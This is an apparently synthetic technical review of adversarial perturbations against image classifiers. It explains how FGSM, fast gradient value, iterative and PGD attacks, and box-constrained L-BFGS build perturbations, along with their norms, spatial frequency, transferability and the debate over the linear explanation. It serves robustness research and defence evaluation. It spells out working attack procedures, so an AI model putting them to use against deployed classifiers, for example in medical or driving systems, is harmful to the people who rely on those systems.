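# The structure of adversarial perturbations from gradient-based and generator-based attacks

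## What a perturbation is and how its structure is described

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a classifier give a wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. People usually still recognise the original picture, perhaps with some faint grain. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made changes to photographs that were hard to see but caused AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label them all "ostrich". The weakness is older than deep networks. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, dates adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004.

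Perturbations that produce the same wrong label can look very different, depending largely on the attack method. One may change every pixel by the same small amount, while another changes only a few pixels by a lot. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of equal size on every pixel. The box-constrained L-BFGS attack, named after a standard optimisation algorithm, searches for a small change that yields a chosen label. In a generator-based attack, the attacker trains a network beforehand, which then outputs the change in a single pass.

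The perturbation is δ = x' − x, where x is the original input and x' is the altered one. Its structure includes where in the image pixels change, by how much, at what spatial frequencies, and how similar the change is from image to image. These properties matter in practice because anyone who builds a filter to remove perturbations has to assume something about what they look like.

### The classifier, its gradient and the attack

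A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h × w pixels has h·w values, and a colour image has three times as many because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every value to lie between 0 and 1, as most papers on the subject do. The network computes one score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest probability. On an adversarial example, the margin is how much the wrong label's score exceeds the next-highest score.

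The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on an image with a known label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient is a list with one entry for each value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

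An attacker can fix a size limit, usually written ε, and look for the change within it that raises the loss most, or fix the wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces it. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) use this distinction to classify attacks in *Adversarial Examples*. Because the first approach doesn't minimize the change, the perturbation may contain more structure than is needed to produce the wrong label.

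In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, and sometimes close to trivial on a dataset with many similar classes. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute, two wolf-like dogs that are separate classes in one large dataset. The results of targeted attacks vary with the choice of target, so Carlini and Wagner ran each evaluation with a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

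Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and "gray-box" covers the cases in between. Gradient methods remain useful in the black-box setting because the attacker can train a substitute network and make adversarial examples against it, which often transfer, or also fool the target. White-box access is less realistic outside the laboratory, but according to NIST, the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case.

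Every method must produce a valid image x', so the attacker clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping changes the perturbation, so a step of +0.1 on a pixel at 0.95 becomes +0.05, and a step of −0.1 on a pure black pixel becomes 0. Image files with 8 bits per value also cannot record a change smaller than 1/255, or about 0.004. Papers often state limits on perturbation size as multiples of this unit, such as 8/255.

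Three datasets recur throughout the literature. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet has some 14 million photographs, and classification research generally uses a subset with 1,000 classes. Yuan and colleagues considered MNIST and CIFAR-10 too easy to attack and to defend, and recommended ImageNet for evaluating attacks. MNIST calls for particular caution because its pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, so a digit stays readable even after every pixel has changed by a quarter of the full range.

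### Size, and a three-pixel example

Most papers state the size of a perturbation in one of three norms. The L0 size is the number of values that differ between x and x'. (Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a pixel that changes in all three colours counts once.) The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the L∞ size is the largest single change. A limit on L∞ allows every pixel to change slightly, while a limit on L0 restricts how many values change but not by how much.

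The L2 size of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels, so comparing it across image sizes needs care. If every value moves by 8/255, the L2 size is about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. Some authors correct for this. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, report "distortion", a root mean square equal to the L2 size divided by the square root of the number of pixels. A distortion of 0.06 on MNIST corresponds to an L2 size of roughly 1.7.

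A toy classifier illustrates how much the choice of norm matters. Suppose an image has three pixels, the score for the wrong label is 0.5·x₁ − 0.2·x₂ + 0.1·x₃, and the label flips once this score rises by 0.08.

To minimize the perturbation's L∞ size, an attacker should move all three pixels by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the score. A step of ε on every pixel raises the score by (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1)·ε = 0.8·ε, so a step of 0.1 is enough. The direction for each pixel is the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this rule for linear models and then applied it to neural networks as FGSM.

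The perturbation with the smallest L2 size changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. It equals 0.08·w/‖w‖², where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² = 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. This is the shortest straight line from the image to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another. *DeepFool* (2015) extends the formula to linear classifiers with many labels.

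A perturbation with the smallest L0 size changes only one pixel. The first pixel needs the smallest change, 0.08/0.5 = 0.16, while the second would need −0.4 and the third +0.8.

| Size to minimise | Change to the three pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 3 | 0.173 | 0.1 |
| L2 | (0.133, −0.053, 0.027) | 3 | 0.146 | 0.133 |
| L0 | (0.16, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

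The L∞ solution changes the third pixel as much as the others, though this contributes only 0.01 of the required 0.08, while the L2 solution hardly changes it. If the attacker takes a slightly larger step than necessary, pixels like this are the first that could return to their original values.

Real networks are not linear, so the example is only a guide. Near a given image, the gradient plays the role of the weights, but it changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the start may not remain the best. Even the most extreme row of the table has a counterpart in practice. Yuan and colleagues describe an attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers that changed a single pixel and produced at least one wrong label for about 71% of the images.

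None of the norms measures what people see, and Carlini and Wagner leave open which is best. Some attacks fall outside the scheme. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) mentions visible patches that cover part of a scene and attacks that replace the whole image with a synthetic one.

Size alone also doesn't explain why a perturbation works. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The difference is due to direction, because random noise raises the classifier's score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so the effects cancel on average, while an adversarial perturbation changes the score the same way at nearly all of them.

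### Location, spatial frequency and similarity

Shuffling the entries of δ across the image leaves all three norms unchanged, so other measures have to describe where the changed pixels are. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), a study of physical attacks that imitate natural damage to objects, uses coverage (the fraction of pixels whose change exceeds a threshold), the area of the largest connected region as a share of the total changed area, and elongation. It makes sense to read these measures together, because a square patch and a step that changes every pixel both score 1 on the largest-region measure, and only coverage distinguishes them.

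Whether the change falls on the object or the background also matters. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compares attacks that alter pixels directly with one that alters an image's encoding inside an image-generating model and then decodes it. The direct attacks produced diffuse, texture-like patterns, while the decoded changes were smooth and concentrated on the object.

Spatial frequency describes how quickly a change varies across the image. A gradual brightening from left to right has a low frequency, a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard the highest one possible. The standard tool is the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform, which *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) sets out for images. It rewrites an M × N image as a sum of waves. Applied to a perturbation, it reads

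F(u,v) = Σₘ Σₙ δ(m,n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)),

where u and v give the number of cycles that fit across the image in each direction. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles. The magnitude of F(u,v) is the strength of one wave, and researchers usually average these magnitudes over many images or add up the energy in a few bands.

Earlier work often described adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise, which is partly right. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) split clean and adversarial images into frequency bands and compared them band by band. After the first split, most of the change was in the high-frequency part, but after the third, the highest band was only the third most affected.

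Findings from 2026 suggest that the size limit affects which frequencies do damage. In tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that low-frequency changes needed an L∞ size of about 16/255 to do the damage that high-frequency changes did at 2/255. Yet *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that, against vision-language models at 8/255, an attack confined to low frequencies succeeded on 79% of 400 samples, and attacks confined to high frequencies were also highly effective. The two results are compatible if low-frequency changes need a larger size limit and 8/255 is large enough, but this is a conjecture because the papers tested different models and measured damage differently. An older review, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), cites evidence that classifiers are more sensitive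 to low frequencies than to high ones.

Differences in data and training probably explain part of the disagreement. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) trained models to rely on particular frequency ranges and found that the same constraint had very different effects on different datasets, with gaps of up to 0.41 in accuracy under attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) likewise reports that a conventionally trained ImageNet model relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. A perturbation's spectrum therefore reflects both the attack and the model. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) uses the spectra of successful perturbations to probe which frequencies a network depends on. For attacks that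 work on a chosen band, *Frame the adversary* (2026) questions picking the band by hand, since the resulting perturbation may not be the strongest one with that frequency structure.

The last property is how similar the perturbations for different images are. A simple measure is the cosine between two perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. The extreme case is a universal perturbation, a single δ that fools a classifier on most images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites fooling rates of around 80% or more for universal perturbations with 4% of the norm of the images.

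Such a result suggests that different images share weak directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced such perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), collected the directions perpendicular to the decision boundary near many images and computed the collection's singular values, which show how many independent directions it effectively contains. The values fell off much faster than those for random directions, so the boundary's orientations around different images are correlated. They hypothesized that a perturbation made from the few shared directions is likely to fool the classifier on many images.

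### Filters and the scoring of attacks

Many proposed defences filter the input before it reaches the classifier. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder that compresses the image into a shorter code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises the difference between input and output, so the autoencoder learns to keep what is typical of the training images and tends to lose the rest, ideally including the perturbation. A denoiser trains on pairs of noisy and clean images and learns to estimate the clean one from the noisy one. An autoencoder trained on such pairs is also a denoiser. Either should remove fine-grained noise more easily than a smooth change that resembles ordinary image content, which is one reason a perturbation's spatial frequency matters. A detector labels the input as genuine or adversarial without repairing it.

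Two measures summarise most experiments. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the label the attacker chose. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and size limit. The two do not always add up to 100%. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images and an untargeted attack flips 600 of those, robust accuracy is 30%. The success rate is 70% if the count includes the 100 images that were already misclassified, and 67% if it excludes them, so comparing success rates between papers requires checking which denominator each paper uses.

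Both figures also depend on what the attacker knew about the defence. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks with this defence in mind and succeeded on every image. Testing a defence against attacks designed with knowledge of it is called adaptive evaluation. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and asks for adaptive tests of any new defence.

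## The fast gradient sign method

FGSM treats the loss as if it were a linear function of the pixels. Write J(x, y) for the loss on image x with correct label y, and g for its gradient at the original image. For a small perturbation,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while no single change exceeds ε. Each pixel adds its own term, so the sign rule from the three-pixel example applies, with the gradient in place of the weights:

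x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The linearised loss then rises by ε·(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), and no other perturbation within the limit raises it further. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the result is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two labels. For a deep network it is an approximation, but computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass.

In the targeted form, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label t and steps the other way:

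x' = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

The sign is negative because lowering the loss for t raises the probability of t. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests using the label with the lowest predicted probability, or a random label, as the target.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered FGSM partly as evidence for their theory that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

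If a unit computes a weighted sum w·x of its n inputs, adding the perturbation ε·sign(w) to x raises that sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect grows in proportion to n, while the perturbation's L∞ size stays at ε. If m is 0.01, a perturbation with ε = 0.25 shifts the sum by about 2 on a 784-pixel MNIST image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of about 0.0013 produces the same shift. That is about a third of the smallest change an 8-bit file can record.

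Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical total effect grows only with √n, which for MNIST's 784 pixels is 28 rather than 784. Training on random noise is therefore poor protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

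Deep networks are not linear, but their designers push them in that direction because linear behaviour makes training easier. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block, passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a perturbation designed for linear models to work on deep ones too, and reported these error rates:

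| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% on clean images) | – |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
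| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two values of ε are on different scales, because the MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, whereas preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. A quarter of the pixel range is also a large and visible change. The paper's only example of a change that people cannot see is a single ImageNet photograph, on which a step of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed the GoogLeNet network's label.

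The RBF network is an exception. It is far from linear because its units respond only to inputs close to a learned centre, and although FGSM often changed its label, its confidence in the wrong label was close to zero. Two other results also fit the theory. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction for a handwritten 4, the maxout network's logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. They also tested other networks on examples made for the maxout network. A shallow softmax classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with only 54.3% for the RBF network.

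### Equal steps, with exceptions

Nearly every pixel in an FGSM perturbation moves by exactly ε, even if it contributes very little, like the third pixel in the earlier example. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) describes this as a loss of information, because the sign keeps the direction for each pixel but discards the rate of change. Background pixels move as far as pixels on the object, and the perturbation looks like dense noise.

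The method fixes the amplitude of the perturbation, but the model determines the pattern of plus and minus signs. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) compared two perturbations published by Goodfellow and colleagues. The one for GoogLeNet was mostly high-frequency and had no visible meaning, while the one for logistic regression on MNIST was mostly low-frequency and resembled the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7.

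The method leaves some pixels unchanged because their gradient is exactly zero, and the sign of zero is zero. This happens, for instance, when a pixel affects the output only through inactive ReLUs. The whole gradient can also vanish. Ozbulak and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero as the network becomes confident in the label used in the loss. Once the entries fall below numerical precision, around 10⁻⁸ in their single-precision example, taking the sign cannot recover them. In a targeted attack this occurs near the end, when the network already predicts the target label. In an untargeted attack it can occur at the start, if the network gives the correct label a probability of almost 1.

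Clipping is the other exception, and it affects much of an MNIST image because the background is pure black. It leaves a pixel unchanged when the step would darken a black pixel or brighten a fully inked one. If 600 of the 784 pixels are black and their gradient signs split evenly, about 300 of them stay unchanged and the rest form a grey speckle. Grey pixels at the edge of a stroke may change by less than ε. Photographs usually have far fewer values at the ends of the range, so describing the perturbation as ±ε almost everywhere is much more accurate for them.

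Since each pixel contributes separately to the linearised loss, the clipped step still maximises that loss among valid images within the limit. However, clipping can reduce the perturbation's L2 and L0 sizes. Without clipping, an MNIST perturbation with ε = 0.25 has an L2 size of 0.25 × 28 = 7. If clipping leaves half the pixels unchanged, the L2 size falls to about 4.9 and the L0 size falls by half. The formula in the original paper has no clipping step, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used software package, lists clipping as an optional setting. Two experiments described as "FGSM on MNIST" may therefore have used perturbations of rather different structure.

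### Fast gradient value

The fast gradient value method, named by Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, keeps the gradient's magnitudes instead of only its signs. Its perturbation is the raw gradient multiplied by a constant, δ = c·∇ₓJ(x, y), so a pixel with ten times the gradient changes ten times as much. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes setting the constant to ε divided by either the gradient's L2 norm, which makes ε the length of the perturbation, or its L∞ norm, which makes ε the largest change to any pixel. In the linear case, the L2 version is the shortest route to the decision boundary.

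Rozsa, Rudd and Boult compared FGSM with the fast gradient value method on MNIST, searching along each method's direction for the smallest step that changed the label. Fast gradient value concentrated its changes and left more of the background unchanged. Its largest change to any pixel (the L∞ norm) was bigger than FGSM's, but its images scored higher on a measure of perceptual similarity that aligns the original and perturbed images and then compares their local brightness, contrast and structure.

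A second study by the same group found an advantage in that crudeness. In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) attacked eight ImageNet networks with 10,000 images and tested whether examples made for one network fooled the others. Of the FGSM examples made for VGG-16, 29% also fooled VGG-19, a close relative. Neither fast gradient value nor a third method reached 10% for any pair of networks. The researchers believe that FGSM's unnecessarily large changes to unimportant pixels help its examples transfer, since a pixel that hardly matters to one network may matter to another. They did not test this by removing those changes. FGSM's perturbations may also have transferred better because they were larger overall in some respects.

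### Repeating the step

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method, an iterative version of FGSM.

1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip each pixel so that it stays within ε of its original value and within the valid range.
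5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

Each step computes xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))). The targeted version again uses the target label and a minus sign. Kurakin and colleagues worked with pixel values from 0 to 255 and set α to 1. They used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25·ε as the number of steps, which is slightly more than the ε steps a pixel needs to reach the limit.

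The structure changes because the gradient is new at every step. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign walks straight to the limit and stays there, while a pixel whose gradient changes sign walks back and forth. With ε = 4, the rule gives five steps, and four pixels might behave like this:

| Gradient signs over five steps | Total change after each step | Final change |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + + | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 4 |
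| + + + + − | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3 |
| + − + + − | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| − − + − − | −1, −2, −1, −2, −3 | −3 |

The last step would have taken the first pixel to 5, but clipping held it at 4. A single FGSM step with ε = 4 would have moved each of these pixels by exactly 4. Five small steps leave magnitudes of 1, 3 and 4, and longer runs produce more levels. These levels do not measure the size of the gradient, because a pixel with a tiny but steady gradient still ends at the limit.

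Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes this idea. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced it as part of an approach that treats robust training as two nested problems. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. After each step, PGD projects the image, which means moving it back to the nearest point in the allowed set. Under an L∞ limit, this is the same pixel-by-pixel clipping. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the limit instead of the original image, and a thorough attacker repeats it from several starting points. The random start gives each pixel its own offset, so the perturbation values spread continuously instead of falling on discrete levels, with many at exactly ±ε because of clipping.

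Kurakin and colleagues compared single-step and iterative attacks on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A single step roughly halved accuracy even at the smallest ε tested, 2 out of 255. Increasing ε to 32 reduced accuracy almost no further, but beyond that it fell towards zero as the noise made the images unrecognisable to people as well. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than the single step for ε below 48. Iterating towards the least likely label was more effective still, and made the network misclassify most images even when ε was small.

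### Objections to the linear explanation

The linear theory does not easily explain the plateau between 2 and 32. If the loss were close to linear, a step ten times as long should have done far more damage, and recomputing the gradient along the way should have helped little. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the second point, that the theory is hard to reconcile with the advantage of iterative attacks over FGSM, which suggests that local non-linearity matters. It proposes instead that the cause is the high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a concept.

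Tanay and Griffin had disputed the argument itself ten years earlier. They wrote that the perturbation's effect on w·x grows with n, but so does w·x, so the ratio between them stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. The perturbations needed an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones to fool the classifiers on 99% of the digits. Both are a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having fifty times as many pixels made the classifier hardly any easier to fool.

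This is a good reply to the claim that dimension alone is enough, although the test favours the reply. The new pixels were interpolated from old ones with a little noise, so they added almost no information and pushed the score the same way as their neighbours. When inputs are more independent and their contributions to w·x partly cancel, the original score grows more slowly than n, and the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues becomes somewhat stronger.

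Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so the only way to change its output was to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which a person would also see as a change of class. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin argue that they arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data, tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary.

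Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the linearity assumption behind FGSM. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and it is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm finds every border that a straight line crosses, and the line between an image and its FGSM counterpart crossed many. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a random direction, though for about a quarter of the images it had no more. Because many regions could still have nearly the same slope, Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error exceeded 250%. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, which is difficult to reconcile with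 the idea that vulnerable networks are the ones that are too linear.

Goodfellow and colleagues partly answered these objections before they were raised. They argued that a perturbation only needs to have a positive dot product with the gradient and be large enough. The gradient may therefore change a great deal in size along the path, as long as most of its components keep the right sign. An error of 250% shows that the linear forecast of the loss is poor, but it doesn't show how often the signs reverse.

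*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces local linearity with the weaker assumption of local convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards around the image, and reports that ordinary ReLU networks develop this property during training. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and at a corner of the L∞ box every pixel has moved by exactly ±ε. The equal steps of FGSM can therefore be right for a curved loss too, even if a single gradient sometimes picks the wrong corner. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) still cites the match between a linear attack and piecewise linear networks as a reason why FGSM does well on ReLU models. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the accuracy lost under FGSM to analyze how linear a trained network is. Linearity remains useful for explaining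 why a single gradient step so often works, but it does not fully explain why adversarial examples exist.

### Single-step attacks in 2025 and 2026

Few specialists now accept resistance to FGSM as evidence of robustness. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls the method a lower bound on attack strength, meaning that a model that fails against it is not robust, but one that withstands it still needs a stronger test. The same paper names PGD with random restarts as the standard reference for L∞ attacks. Other recent work goes further and uses AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models.

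The reason for the shift is gradient masking, in which a defence hides or distorts the gradient without removing the weakness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that masking inflated many early robustness estimates. PGD estimates can be inflated too. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that PGD results depend on settings such as the attack configuration, and that the scores of many apparently reliable models dropped when AutoAttack's creators retested them.

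FGSM is still useful for its speed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that generating one AutoAttack example takes dozens of forward and backward passes. To save computation, its experiments used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and 40 steps instead of the default 100. A single-step attack suits studies that need a very large number of examples. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, for instance, uses FGSM to obtain upper bounds on the distance from many sampled points to the decision boundary. If a step of a given size changes the label, the boundary is at most that far away.

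Adversarial training also benefits from a fast attack, since every batch of images needs fresh perturbations. Fast adversarial training uses one FGSM step per image, but this risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single step and abruptly loses its resistance to iterative attacks. High accuracy under FGSM then gives a false impression of the network's robustness.

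In applied work, FGSM tends to appear alongside a stronger attack. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents it as a foundation for testing but generates its main adversarial examples with PGD. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison designed for students to reproduce, runs both to avoid relying on one. FGSM has a larger role in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), which asks AI agents to audit medical classifiers and uses FGSM as the main gradient-based test, partly because it requires little compute. The paper notes that FGSM covers only one attack surface, and the overall score has other components. But the hardened classifiers in the task were trained on FGSM perturbations, so their better results under FGSM are weak evidence of robustness to PGD.

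## Box-constrained L-BFGS and later optimisation attacks

The attack that Szegedy and colleagues used a year before FGSM has no fixed size limit. It takes a target label t and looks for the closest valid image to which the classifier gives that label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ in [0, 1],

where C is the label the classifier chooses. A solution exists as long as some valid image has the label t, but *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) points out that nothing guarantees a small one.

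The condition on the label is awkward because a label jumps from one value to another, leaving no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the target label. In the form used here, the problem becomes

minimise c·‖δ‖₂² + J(x + δ, t) with every value of x + δ in [0, 1].

The positive number c sets the relative weight of the two terms. A larger c favours a smaller change over reaching the target label.

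Sources differ on whether to square the distance. Szegedy and colleagues did not, and neither do Yuan and colleagues, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) does. Squaring doesn't change which δ is shortest, but it changes what a given value of c means. Some later attacks multiply the loss by c instead of the distance, which reverses the effect of c. The original paper is confusing here because it multiplies the distance by c and then looks for the minimum c that produces the target label. Taken literally, this would put almost no penalty on the perturbation's size. When c multiplies the distance, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces the target label.

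### Running the search

L-BFGS is a general method for finding the minimum of a smooth function. It uses the gradient and an estimate of the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. In one dimension, for example, if a step of 0.1 changes the slope from −2 to −1.5, the curvature is about 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the slope should reach zero after another 1.5/5 = 0.3.

With many pixels, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, and the ideal step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of this matrix. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries. Instead of building it, L-BFGS stores only the last few steps, each paired with the change in the gradient over that step, and approximates the product from these pairs. Ten pairs contain about three million numbers.

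The box-constrained version, L-BFGS-B, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. A pixel that reaches either limit stays there as long as following the gradient would move it out of range, while the algorithm continues to adjust the others.

The complete attack wraps this solver in a search over c:

1. Choose a target label and a starting value of c.
2. Run L-BFGS-B from the original image until it settles.
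3. Check whether the classifier gives the result the target label.
4. If it does, save the perturbation and raise c to look for a smaller one. If it doesn't, lower c.
5. Once one value has worked and a larger one has failed, try the midpoint, and keep halving the gap.

Suppose the attack succeeds at c = 0.1 and fails at c = 1. The attacker next tries 0.55 and, if that fails, 0.325. Ten halvings in total narrow the gap to less than 0.001.

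The result applies to one image and one target label. A different image has different gradients and a different distance to the decision boundary, so the attacker has to repeat the optimisation and the search for c. With ten values of c and 100 iterations for each, a single image takes at least 1,000 forward and backward passes, compared with one for FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the attack found adversarial examples reliably but took too much computation to run inside a training loop. DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary of a linearised classifier, later found slightly smaller perturbations more than 30 times faster, according to Wiyatno and colleagues. However, DeepFool is untargeted, which makes its problem easier.

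### The distortions reported in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues attacked several small MNIST classifiers, and each one misclassified every image altered to fool it. The average distortion, measured as the root mean square change per pixel, ranged from 0.058 (an L2 norm of about 1.6) for a network with two hidden layers to 0.14 (about 3.9) for a linear classifier trained with a strong penalty on large weights. The linear classifier also misclassified about 20% of unaltered test images, so it is a poor example of robustness.

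On AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 intensity levels in an 8-bit image. This shows how small the changes can be, but the average covers only 64 images, so it is a weak basis for comparing networks.

All of these figures are upper bounds on the smallest possible change. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their penalty method would be exact if the loss were convex, but the loss of a neural network generally is not. L-BFGS can therefore stop at a local minimum, where every small move makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

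### Why the changes are uneven but rarely zero

At the point where the search settles, the slope of the distance term balances the slope of the loss at every pixel that is free to move. The distance term has slope 2cδᵢ, so

δᵢ = −(1/2c)·∂J(x + δ, t)/∂xᵢ.

Each pixel changes in proportion to its influence on the loss, much as in the smallest-L2 solution for a linear score. This is its influence at the altered image, which may differ from its influence at the original.

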